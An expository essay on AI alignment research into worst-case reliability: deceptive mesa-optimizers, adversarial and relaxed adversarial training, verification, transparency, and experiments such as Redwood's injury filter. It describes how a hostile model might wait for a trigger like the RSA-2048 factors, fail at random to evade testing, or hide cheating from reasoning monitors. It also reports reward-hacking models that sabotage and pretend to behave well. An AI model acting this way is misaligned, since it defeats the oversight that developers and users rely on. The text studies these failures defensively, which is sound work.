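Christiano did not think it mattered much in itself whether fast programs are safe, because real training favours simple programs as well as fast ones. He was already fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and favours short ones, however long they take to run. A short program that simulates a whole world can contain agents with aims of their own. Neural networks might therefore be unsafe even if fast programs are safe.

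### A new name

Hubinger and colleagues replaced the term "optimization daemon" with "mesa-optimizer" because they thought the old term, which came out of discussions about humans and evolution, made people imagine something too human. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta". The training process is the base optimizer, which searches for a model that scores well on the base objective. If the resulting model also searches, by comparing possible plans or answers against an objective of its own, it is a mesa-optimizer and that objective is its mesa-objective.

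The problem can be divided in two. Outer alignment means choosing a base objective that matches what the developers want, and inner alignment means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Iterated amplification is mainly an attempt to supply a good base objective, so the inner problem would remain unsolved even if the tree worked perfectly.

The new terms also changed the meaning slightly. A mesa-optimizer is the neural network itself when it carries out a search, not a separate agent inside it. It may also be harmless, whereas "daemon" suggested hostility. Hubinger and colleagues called the worrying case deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to behave as if it shared the base objective when it does not.

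They also asked when training would produce a model that searches, and their answer is not encouraging for distillation. They measure optimization in bits, each of which cuts the remaining possibilities in half. Suppose training can supply P bits in total and has to prepare a model for N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different response. Training can spend everything on tuning those responses, or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search that supplies x bits whenever the model runs. Each situation then receives

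(P − f(x))/N + x

For illustration, let P be 10,000 and let a search worth 50 bits cost 1,000 bits to build.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 20 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 59 |

In a toy model that Hubinger and colleagues say rests on many questionable assumptions, search outperforms tuned responses when the tasks are varied but not when they are narrow. A model that has to answer any question the Hughs could answer faces about as varied a set of tasks as a model can. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that predicting people may require something like human judgment, including motives of its own, and a network that learns to imitate Hugh would need to predict people very well.

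They had in mind a model more advanced than any that existed in 2019. They said that machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that nobody knew whether later ones would.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the worry about hostility is misplaced when a model is trained by imitation. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction, so an AI that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human. Training pushes an advanced learner towards good imitation, so they think anyone who expects such an outcome needs a careful argument for it.

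Cohen and Hutter then criticise six arguments of this kind, including one about simulated worlds that Christiano published in 2016. In it, a predictor simulates a world whose intelligent inhabitants guess that somebody is using the simulation. The inhabitants predict our world accurately for a long time and then insert a well-chosen mistake. Cohen and Hutter reply that the inhabitants must pick our world from a range of possible ones, so a predictor could use that same range directly, without the inhabitants. They say this hypothesis is simpler and explains the observations equally well.

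In arguing against deceptive alignment, they accept that a network might contain a goal-directed process, but they see little reason for it to plan for life after training. Its choices have only ever affected one short calculation, and the simplest account of its situation is that they can affect nothing else. The network may contain a lot of information about the outside world, perhaps including the computer it runs on, but connecting its own choices to that information would take extra complexity.

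They also doubt that such a process could survive training. Its only useful job would be to approve the work of the part of the network that imitates humans, and "a rock could do that", so training should wear it away or put its connections to better use. They do not consider this argument conclusive, because the details depend on how developers build the network.

Both parts make hidden hostility less likely, and they resemble Christiano's own intuition about small circuits. But Cohen and Hutter do not say how much extra complexity a scheming network would need, and the dispute between Christiano and Cohen over ε/δ was about this quantity. A general tendency to remove useless parts also does not show that training will remove the parts used for scheming before the model goes into use.

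The basic argument also fits iterated amplification badly. Its models imitate a person only in the first round. After that they imitate groups that are supposed to become capable of things no person has ever done, so the fact that no person has taken over the world is little evidence of what these groups would do. Since no Hugh has ever held that much power, the training examples will not show what he would do with it.

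Christiano planned to use reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and Cohen and Hutter count long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning among the really dangerous systems. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), they and two other researchers examined a common compromise. Developers train a model to predict human text, then improve it with reinforcement learning while penalising it for straying too far from the original predictor. All the leading language models of the time were trained this way, and the researchers found that the penalty can be an unreliable safeguard.

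### Learning more than the lesson

Reinforcement learning can teach a model more than the behaviour that earns its reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks that allowed such cheating. As expected, it learned to cheat. Without being trained to, it also began to reason about malicious goals, pretend to be better behaved than it was, cooperate with people who had harmful aims, and attempt sabotage when it worked as a programming agent.

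They next gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style questions. It then behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. As in the red-door maze, good behaviour on one kind of input did not carry over to another.

In another version, the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Rewarding the same behaviour therefore produced very different models, depending on what the cheating meant in context. This is direct evidence that a score does not determine what a model learns to aim at.

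The experiment is weaker evidence about a model trained by honest Hughs. Its reward was faulty, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks with loopholes, whereas according to the argument for daemons, a model can turn hostile even if the training signal is perfect. The model also misbehaved openly enough for ordinary tests to catch it. But no real overseer will catch every cheat, and the experiment suggests that rewarding the missed ones may lead the model to misbehave in ways that go well beyond cheating.

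## How was training supposed to rule out catastrophic failures?

A hostile model can pass any test that it can distinguish from real use, so Christiano wanted a training method that would ensure a model never fails catastrophically on any input. Ordinary machine learning does not attempt this. Developers usually train a system on one set of data and test it on another, which measures how well it does on average (DeepMind, 2019). An adviser could have an almost perfect average even if it deliberately gave the city council harmful advice on one question in a million.

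### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano set out the problem on 28 May 2016 in *Learning with catastrophes*. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A system that learns only from its own experience would have to do this at least once to learn not to.

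Christiano supposes that the trainers have an oracle that can read a transcript of what an agent saw and did and decide whether it is catastrophic. The oracle could simply be a quality analyst. Because it can judge invented transcripts as well as real ones, the agent can learn from hypothetical catastrophes before it is deployed. After deployment, there is no time to consult the oracle about each action, and a single catastrophe counts as total failure.

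The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation people could reasonably expect it to handle. Christiano also assumes that some policies would avoid catastrophe no matter what happened. The agent's goal is to earn as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

With unlimited access to the oracle, the trainers can run the agent in every possible environment before each real task. If any transcript is catastrophic, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. If the agent is a competent learner, this process ends, because the number of corrections is at most the time it takes to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of tasks.

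Checking every possible environment for catastrophic failures would take too long. An environment made of just 100 yes-or-no observations can take about 10³⁰ forms, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. Christiano replaced this search with a game between the agent and an adversary, a second learner that plays the part of the environment. The adversary earns +1 if the transcript is catastrophic and −1 if it is not, and the agent trains on every game it loses. The agent moves on to a real task only after the adversary has failed a fixed number of times in a row. The trainers hope that if the adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, real tasks will not cause one either.

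Christiano discussed the game in more detail in a post called "Red teams", a term for people who attack their own side's defences to find the weak points. He thought the approach had serious problems and could not work on its own, but that other techniques could make up for some of those problems.

One commenter questioned the assumption that some policy is always safe. If the oracle judges only by outcomes and counts the collapse of the tunnel as a catastrophe, no adviser can pass in a possible world where an earthquake destroys the tunnel whatever the adviser says. The trainers must either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge the agent's decisions. Christiano's oracle already looks for bad decisions, so the objection does not defeat his plan. But the commenter pointed out that the trainers would then be teaching something closer to a very robust form of corrigibility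 than a guarantee against catastrophes. He also suspected that an agent might not need this training, since even a corrigible agent with little ability would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice.

*Online Learning 2*, a formal follow-up, gives conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, but says they seem "very tricky to meet". For example, training and use must be separate, because mistakes are harmless only during training. An AI that could escape from its training simulation would break this condition.

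### Why malign failures might be easier to exclude

In a post on 1 February 2018, Christiano called the difficulty of achieving good worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing machine learning methods might be impossible. He did not claim that his suggestions were new, and described himself as an outsider to the fields they came from.

Christiano made the goal more modest by giving up on eliminating benign failures in the worst case, which he thought was neither necessary nor possible. Benign failures can be disastrous if the stakes are high enough, but they do not consistently push the world away from what people value. He included cases where an outside attacker exploits the model's mistakes, as hackers exploit faulty software. He considered malign failures less likely and thought it might be possible to rule them out completely.

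Christiano admitted that the line between the two can blur. A small error in a system's understanding of what people want can make a powerful search work against them, as when the Hughs optimised an incomplete summary of the city's values. He hoped that aiming for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour would sharpen the line, but called this hope "highly speculative".

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) credits Christiano with the distinction between benign and malign failures. It uses the distinction to classify experiments that two research groups published in 2022, in which agents trained by reinforcement learning competently pursued the wrong objective in new situations. This behavior fits the paper's definition of a malign failure, but an agent can behave this way without concealing anything. Christiano's worst case also includes models that hide their aims.

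Training can exclude malign failures only if someone can recognise them. Christiano thought his techniques were much more likely to work if the overseer was significantly smarter than the model. Suppose the model drafts a construction contract with a clause that makes the second line almost impossible to cancel. An overseer less skilled than the model may take the clause for ordinary legal caution. A more capable one can work out what the clause does and, with informed oversight, why the model put it there. The trainers can then aim for a model that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophically bad.

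Christiano believed that earlier researchers were pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than the people who checked them. Amplification was supposed to make the overseer smarter than the model, but the overseer still has to see a bad output before it can object. Christiano proposed three kinds of technique for finding such outputs. He had dropped a fourth, related to his plan to compare a million predictors.

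### Adversarial training

The adversary from the 2016 game looks for inputs on which the model fails catastrophically, and the trainers teach the model to handle each input it finds. Some failures remain however long the adversary searches. Christiano supposed that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find.

| Failure | Time to find it |
|---|---|
| 10th | 17 minutes |
| 20th | 12 days |
| 30th | 34 years |
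| 40th | 35,000 years |

Under this assumption, an adversary needs about a thousand times as much computation to find ten more failures. The world contains far more variety than any training process can produce, so the model will eventually fail in ways the adversary never found. If a model receives a million times as much input in use as the adversary could produce in training, it may have about 20 more failures.

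Christiano suggested six ways to make the adversary's job easier. The transit examples are illustrations.

| Help for the adversary | How it might work in the transit case |
|---|---|
| Show it the model's reasoning | It notices that the model keeps track of whether an auditor is present, and writes questions that vary this |
| Count more things as catastrophic | A model that works out how it could mislead an auditor fails, even if it does not do so |
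| Combine it with verification | Partial proofs tell it where to look, and it may use some imaginary inputs |
| Let it control some of the model's internal calculations | It switches on the model's internal signal for "the auditor has left" without writing a message that would convince the model |
| Make the model's inputs easier to fake | The model reads a short standard form in place of the council's letters |
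| Amplify it | A group of copies plays the adversary |

Control over the internal calculations is probably the most powerful of these, but it is hard to limit. The adversary needs enough control to produce any failure that could occur naturally, but with too much it can make any model fail. For example, an adversary that could overwrite the model's final answer could make even an honest model recommend the wrong line, and the trainers would learn nothing from the failure.

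Adversarial training might also take a very long time or never converge, because each correction can create a new weakness. Christiano thought these were important research problems but less likely to be fatal than failures the adversary misses.

### Verification

A proof that no bad input exists would not depend on how hard anyone had searched for one. But Christiano thought it was extremely difficult to prove anything interesting about a large neural network, and unclear what people should try to prove.

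He was fairly hopeful that the proofs would be manageable, because trainers can shape the model to make them easier and need only prove a simple property that the model satisfies by a wide margin. An invented example shows why the margin matters. A small program takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, calculates u = x and v = 1 − x, and outputs u + v. An output above 3 would be a catastrophe. There are too many values of *x* to test them all. A proof can instead let an adversary choose u and v separately, each between 0 and 1, even though no real input makes both of them 1. The output still cannot exceed 2, so the program is safe. If the limit were 1.5, the adversary could exceed it with u = v = 1, and the proof would fail even though the program's true output is always 1.

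The second obstacle at first seemed unfixable to Christiano. A verifier needs an exact statement of what the model must never do, and nobody can write an exact definition of betraying the council. He suggested three possible ways around this but found none satisfactory on its own.

An output can be defined as bad if the overseer would call it bad. But an overseer that includes people is a physical process, and a proof needs a mathematical object, so developers must train a model of the overseer, which might itself be unreliable. Christiano thought this was still a small step forward, because the model isn't needed for everyday work and can therefore be very slow. Verification would then transfer its reliability to a fast model. For example, developers could build a slow model of Hugh that checks itself in many ways, then prove that the fast adviser never does anything the slow model would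 call a betrayal.

Amplification suggests a way to repeat this. If the developers have a trusted model of a person, they can build a trusted model of a group of such people, use it to verify the next model, and repeat the process. The remaining problem is the first step, where they could restrict the questions to a small range, train a weaker model, or start from an explicit core for reasoning without any human.

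Christiano's third idea does not need an exact definition. It treats searching for a bad input and proving that none exists as two views of one problem, called the primal and the dual. In the primal problem, the adversary has to find a single bad input. The most obvious solution to the dual problem is to list every input and show that each one is safe, but this list is exponentially long. A proof system shortens the proof by giving the adversary extra moves, such as choosing u and v separately. If the adversary still fails, a short argument covers all the real inputs at once. In one family of proofs, the adversary may offer a "pseudodistribution", which passes a limited set of tests for being a probability distribution over inputs but may not be one.

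Christiano proposed extending an overseer's judgement to these imaginary attacks, then training an adversary to find them. As in ordinary adversarial training, the overseer would only have to recognise a catastrophe when shown one. In the toy program, the overseer would have to say whether the combination u = v = 1 is dangerous. The trainers would no longer get a proof in the usual sense. Christiano thought the result would instead have "a subtle statistical interpretation", and he left open how much confidence it would justify.

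### Transparency

The trainers can also look inside the model. Christiano illustrated this with a story he called exotic and somewhat implausible, in which aliens simulate human evolution to produce a mathematician. The aliens take some people out of the simulation, set them alien mathematical problems, and breed only from those who solve them faithfully. After a few generations, everybody works hard on every problem, and the aliens conclude that the humans always will. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

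Christiano thought that humans who behave this way must keep checking whether they can escape, even on days when they cannot. He expected the same of a model that would turn malign under certain conditions, which in some sense must test for those conditions during training, even though the test always gives the same result there. If the transit adviser plans to betray the council once the auditor leaves, part of it has to keep track of whether the auditor is still there.

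Christiano treated malign failures separately mainly because he thought inspectors could look for their causes by studying the model on its training questions, without considering everything it might do. He argued that gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments that improve a model's performance, can make a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must use machinery that training has exercised. Benign failures give inspectors much less to find, because the model may simply lack useful machinery for an unfamiliar case. Christiano warned that the argument was extremely subtle and that it would be easy to go wrong without more precise definitions.

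Under this argument, inspectors know where to look, but they may still fail to recognise what they see. One critic suggested to Christiano that a misaligned agent might devote 99% of its thinking to exactly what a corrigible agent would do and 1% to deciding when to turn on its users. There are so many ways to hide that 1% that inspectors would need to understand the agent completely, which the critic did not expect anything like existing methods to make possible. Christiano's argument implies that the 1% is active in training, so inspectors know which calculations contain it, but they would still have to understand nearly all of those calculations to rule out a plot.

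Christiano again proposed amplification as the remedy. An inspector probably has to be much smarter than a model to understand its thinking in depth, and amplification might keep the inspectors ahead. If so, methods that researchers develop today on models they can understand may still be useful later, when amplified systems inspect correspondingly stronger models.

Inspectors who find a plot in a model also need to fix it, which they could do by writing examples that trigger the plot and training the model to behave well on them. Christiano warned that many rounds of this may remove only the failures the trainers can understand. As an invented example, suppose 100 models contain plots and inspectors spot 90 of them. If the trainers discard those 90, ten bad models pass inspection. If they retrain the 90 instead, and one time in five the retraining hides the plot without removing it, 28 bad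 models pass, the original ten plus 18 whose plots the retraining hid.

He therefore thought that trainers should use transparency in this way only if they were very confident in their tools. If they had any doubts and found even one potential catastrophe, he thought they should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah replied that all of these techniques would be useful but that he saw no reason to expect guarantees from them. An adversary with enough extra information might find every way for a model to fail, but the trainers would also have to know that it had found them all, and Shah did not see how they could have a strong argument for this. Christiano did not answer that point in the discussion. It is the hardest one to answer, because when an adversary finds no failures, the model may be safe or the search may have missed them.

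Shah agreed that verification might in theory carry a guarantee from one model to the next, but he thought it would take too much computation in practice. Most methods assume that the verifier can query the specification quickly and without limit, but here the specification is a slow model of an overseer. Christiano replied that if the specification takes somewhat more computation to run than the model, verification should take only somewhat more computation.

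Shah then refined his objection, saying he expected a worst-case guarantee to need many orders of magnitude more queries than training, and the gap to grow with the environment's complexity. Christiano doubted this was true in general. A model that gives random answers does not plot against anybody, so the requirement not to plot may be easy to satisfy, while learning to give good advice on transit lines may take almost all of a model's capacity. In such a case, verification might add little to the total work. Shah accepted that the gap did not always exist and so was not a clear obstruction.

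Much therefore depends on whether the property really is easy. Christiano thought that corrigibility was, but Yudkowsky had disputed this.

Shah's objection to transparency was partly a misunderstanding. He thought Christiano was assuming that a model cannot behave intelligently outside the situations it was trained on, which Shah found plausible but far from certain. Christiano replied that a model may do very intelligent things in new situations, but the parts that do them must also have done something in training, because only training made them intelligent. Shah found this clearer, but he still thought inspectors probably could not guarantee that their tools would reveal every failure in a form they understood.

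Christiano thought that failing to solve the problem would cast serious doubt on whether people could align machine learning at all, even if they only cared about avoiding malign failures and had an overseer who could recognise them. But he had found no convincing reason why any of the three approaches must fail, and he thought they would support one another.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

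Evan Hubinger developed the combination furthest in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which he wrote at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano. He wanted a guarantee that a model always behaves acceptably. Christiano counts honest mistakes as acceptable, as well as doing nothing useful. Acceptable behaviour should be enough to keep people safe if the model also does well on average, and requiring it should not make a hard task much harder.

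An adversary cannot always produce the input that would expose a bad model. Christiano's example is again RSA-2048, a number whose factors nobody knows. A deceptive model could behave perfectly until it receives a message containing the factors. The model can check them with a single multiplication, but the adversary would have to find them. Somebody may well publish the factors one day, and the model would then misbehave. The same strategy works whenever a condition is easier to check than to bring about. A model could also simply wait until after training, because one that has read a lot of web text may be able to tell that a message describes events from a later date.

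Christiano's solution was to let the adversary describe a message instead of writing it, for example as "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. The overseer then has to judge what the model would do with a message of that kind. The descriptions must be restricted somehow, because an adversary could otherwise propose "any message that would make the model betray the council", and no model could pass.

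Hubinger replaced the restriction with probabilities. For any description α, the overseer estimates how likely it is that a matching input will turn up in use and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The model's penalty is the largest value of

P(α) × P(unacceptable | α)

that the adversary can find. Every such product is at most the model's total chance of unacceptable behaviour in use, and it equals the total if α covers all the bad cases. Some invented figures for the transit adviser show how the penalty works.

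| Description | Chance that it comes up | Chance of betrayal if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| The council has dismissed its auditor | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| The message mentions a tunnel | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The adversary would choose the case of the dismissed auditor, and training would push that probability down until another description gave a larger product. The adversary may now also propose "any message that would make the model betray the council". This is harmless, because a good overseer will reply that such messages almost never occur for a trustworthy model. But the overseer then has to find out whether the model is trustworthy without any help from the adversary.

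### Failures that testing cannot exclude

Hubinger also worked out how far ordinary testing could go without such a scheme. Suppose a model fails at random with some fixed probability at each step, and that before training every value of this probability seems equally likely. If the model has behaved acceptably in all *m* steps of training, the chance that it fails at least once in *n* steps of use is

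n / (m + n + 1)

After a million training steps without a failure, the risk of failure is 0.1% over a thousand steps of use and 50% over a million, and failure is almost certain over a billion. This is not very reassuring, because a successful system will spend far longer in use than in training. The risk of disaster is much smaller if people can recover from one failure and it would take several to cause a disaster. Hubinger also acknowledges that the starting assumption is pessimistic, since one might expect random failures of this kind to be rare.

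The formula holds only if the model sees the same kinds of input in use as in training. A deceptive model will look for any difference. If it finds none, it may deliberately fail at random, since the failure might come in use rather than in training. At the best rate for this strategy, a model that has survived training has an n/(m + n) chance of failing in use, practically the same as the formula gives. So developers who could hide every difference between training and use would get some protection even from a hostile model, though probably not enough for a system that millions of people use.

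Some of Hubinger's other cases are harder to handle. A model may behave well only because it has not yet thought of deception, and may begin to deceive people when it has more time or information. The overseer then has to rule out bad behaviour in every situation the model might later encounter, although the model does not yet contain a deceptive plan to find. Another model might gain a good understanding of what the overseer objects to, and use it to misbehave when he will not notice. Or a trustworthy model might run its own learning process, whose products are untrustworthy.

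### What the overseer must know

Relaxed adversarial training relies on the amplified model to propose the descriptions, estimate their probabilities and decide what counts as unacceptable. If the model is hostile, the amplified version may be hostile as well. Hubinger suggested relying on an earlier version that people already trust. Suppose a good model needs at least 1,000 training steps to become able to deceive its amplified predecessor. The trainers can stop just before then and have the trusted version do a binary search through those steps. About ten checks would find the step at which bad behaviour entered, and the trainers could retrain from the step before it. This works as long as the trainers know roughly how many steps it takes before deception becomes possible, and the trusted version can recognise the bad behaviour.

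Uncertainty helps the overseer reject a bad model. The adversary only has to stop the overseer from becoming confident that the model would not betray the council, and a careful overseer starts out far from confident. But the same caution makes it hard for a good model to pass, because the overseer must become very sure of how it would behave in situations that nobody can create. He can do this only if he can see how the model makes its decisions. Hubinger therefore considered the most critical condition to be that a model exists that is both capable and transparent enough.

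To meet this requirement, the overseer would have to know what facts the model relies on, what most affects its decisions, what it would do in situations like the RSA-2048 case and, if it searches for plans, what goal it uses to choose among them. Hubinger drew on ascription universality to conclude that the amplified model must have more information about the model than the model has about itself. Trainers could examine the finished network, reward the model for being easy to understand, or design a network whose parts have separate jobs. One design would keep the goal apart from the model's knowledge of the world, so that inspectors could read the goal directly. Another would have no goal, and a person would use its knowledge to make the decisions, but Hubinger worried that this might not keep up with rival systems.

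None of this gave the overseer a way to calculate the probabilities. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, now works on a version of this problem. It plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Running the model on many sampled inputs would give an estimate, but would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a trillion inputs. ARC hopes instead to calculate the estimate from the model's structure, and conjectures that some method of this kind can do at least as well on average as sampling for any network design. The method has to be adversarially robust, because training a model to lower the estimate also selects for models whose risk the method underestimates.

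## What have tests of worst-case training found?

In December 2018, ten months after Christiano's post on worst-case performance, researchers at DeepMind showed that ordinary testing can miss a failure that a guided search finds in minutes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company that decides one accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its car has accidents less often than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to test-drive it for at least that distance.

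### A faster search for failures

Uesato and colleagues tried a quicker method on two simulated agents. One drove a car around tracks of varying shapes and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. After 300,000 training attempts, a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester who watched 10,000 attempts would have had a 91% chance of seeing no falls.

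An agent fails much more often early in training than later, but usually in related ways. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a second network on records from that early period to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent was to fail. They then drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

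| Typical result | Simulated car | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random attempts needed to see a failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Attempts needed with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time needed with random attempts | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time needed with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time needed to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

They also tried a simpler search that re-ran the agent from every starting position where it had failed in training. One humanoid agent could handle all of those positions, so the search found no failures, but the agent still fell from other positions. This was Christiano's main worry about adversarial training.

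A search that looks only for trouble exaggerates the risk, so Uesato and colleagues corrected for this when they estimated how often an agent fails. If xᵢ is the starting condition of the i-th test, p(xᵢ) is its probability in ordinary use and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the tests, the estimate from *n* tests is

(1/n) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise. A track that is ten times as common in the tests as in ordinary use therefore counts for a tenth as much. To come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 attempts with the humanoid instead of 510,000. They also compared 50 saved versions of one humanoid. With random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the testers had no way to choose among them. The guided estimate picked out a version more than three times as reliable.

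If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous situation as safe, the tests will rarely include it, and the estimated risk will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues accept that the method is insufficient when the final agent fails in ways very unlike its earlier failures. Deception by a hostile model would probably be such a case, because an early version of the transit adviser that is too simple to plan a betrayal gives the predictor no examples of betrayal to learn from.

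The researchers tested finished agents and did not train them on the resulting failures. They searched only situations that could come up in ordinary use, and they used the simulator to determine what counted as a failure. Nobody has a simulator that can determine whether an adviser has betrayed a city council.

### Stories without injuries

Christiano proposed a later experiment that did train on the failures and used human judges. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, ran it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, in which a language model read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth. The catastrophe to avoid was deliberately simple: introducing an injury to any character.

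The researchers trained a second, much smaller model as a filter instead of retraining the model that wrote the sentences. The filter scored how likely each proposed sentence was to involve an injury. If the score was above about 0.2%, the system discarded the sentence and the writing model generated another. This cut-off was so strict that the filter also discarded roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, but people who compared filtered and unfiltered stories still liked them about equally.

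After training a first filter on about 166,000 labelled examples, Ziegler and colleagues attacked it in three rounds and trained on the results of each round:

- Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the filter would miss.
- GPT-3 paraphrased those stories in several ways, and contractors checked the new versions.
- Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and listed replacements that would lower it.

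| Measure | First filter | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a contractor to find a miss, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time for a contractor to find a miss, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The final filter also resisted most of the attacks that had worked on earlier ones. The attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on the earlier filters, which suggests that the training had fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. The injuries it missed tended to be less blatant. One of the first filter's worst misses was a remark that a character had lost his only hand, while a comparable miss by the final filter only implied that a character's father was dead.

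Doubling the time an attacker needs is a small gain by Christiano's standard, equivalent in his illustration to removing a single failure. Going from 26 minutes to 1,000 years would take about 24 more doublings.

The training had no measurable effect on ordinary stories, partly because the strict cut-off had already made misses so rare. Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 new examples and found two misses. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0002% to 0.007%, so even a test this large could not have distinguished a good filter from one ten times better. It also works out at about 27 injuries for every million sentences that the filter lets through.

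### Second thoughts

In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". He also explained the team's two measures. The contractors' attacks stand in for the unfamiliar inputs that a deceptive model might wait for before acting, and the test on ordinary stories is meant to detect a model that fails at random. Hubinger had analysed both strategies in 2019.

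Ziegler went further in September 2022, writing in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (published under the name dmz) that the team regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. One researcher had since used the rewriting tool to construct a glaring failure in about 40 minutes. The filter put the chance of an injury at 0.10% for a gentle garden scene in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly.

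Ziegler gave several reasons for the weak result. The team had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the filter never trained on the worst ones. The filter was also too small to learn much from its examples. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious.

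He suspected that much of the measured improvement was not general. The filter may have learned to recognise stories that looked written by an attacker and to treat only those more cautiously. He expected the same problem with much more powerful systems, because a model that can tell attacks from ordinary inputs can learn to handle the attacks without changing its behaviour on other inputs.

A commenter reported that GPT-3 also missed the exploding eyes when asked directly, but found the injury when told to work through the text step by step. Redwood researcher Nate Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because his team had tailored the attack to its own filter. The important measure is how long an attacker with the same tools would need to beat the new model.

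Ziegler's most important criticism concerns the task. The filter failed when it did not understand that a sentence described an injury. That is a benign failure, so the experiment tested something Christiano had never promised. Ziegler wanted future work to use catastrophes that only a capable model can cause, such as breaking into a data centre and feeding false readings to its operators. A model can avoid these by not doing them. He thought the project was evidence that researchers cannot easily achieve robustness while making many mistakes, but little evidence about whether a better-designed attempt could succeed.

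The team moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested a failure closer to the one Christiano feared. They deliberately planted a hidden behaviour in a language model and found that safety training can leave it in place. This result gives no evidence about how often training would produce such a behaviour.

None of these experiments produced a proof. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that others might calculate an upper limit on a filter's failure rate by semidefinite relaxation, a technique that allows the adversary moves it could not really make, much as Christiano had proposed. The work they cite concerns small changes to pictures given to image classifiers, where the inputs to check and the right answer are known exactly. Neither is known for a story, let alone a transit plan.

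### Penalising what a model writes

Christiano's warning that retraining may only hide the plots inspectors find has been tested more directly, though by accident. In 2018 he was thinking of tools that inspect a network's internal calculations. Today's models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, or have another model read it, for signs of misbehaviour. This is much easier than inspecting the calculations, but it works only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

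Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a fuller account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% while it wrote less about cheating in its reasoning, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, the number the model didn't mention rose from about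 11 to about 46.

Google also had a comparable run in which the trainers hid the reasoning from the grader, and the model's discussion of cheating stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that the penalty on the reasoning, rather than some other effect of training, caused the silence.

This fits Christiano's warning closely. Training removed the evidence that the inspectors relied on, while the behaviour itself became more common. This took only a simple penalty and an ordinary incentive to cheat, in a model that nobody describes as plotting. But it was one small run, and the hidden behaviour was cheating on tasks, which Google could still detect from the solutions. The case also concerns text that a model writes, which training can change without changing much else. The internal calculations that Christiano wanted inspectors to examine may be harder to disguise through training, because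 the model needs them to do its work.

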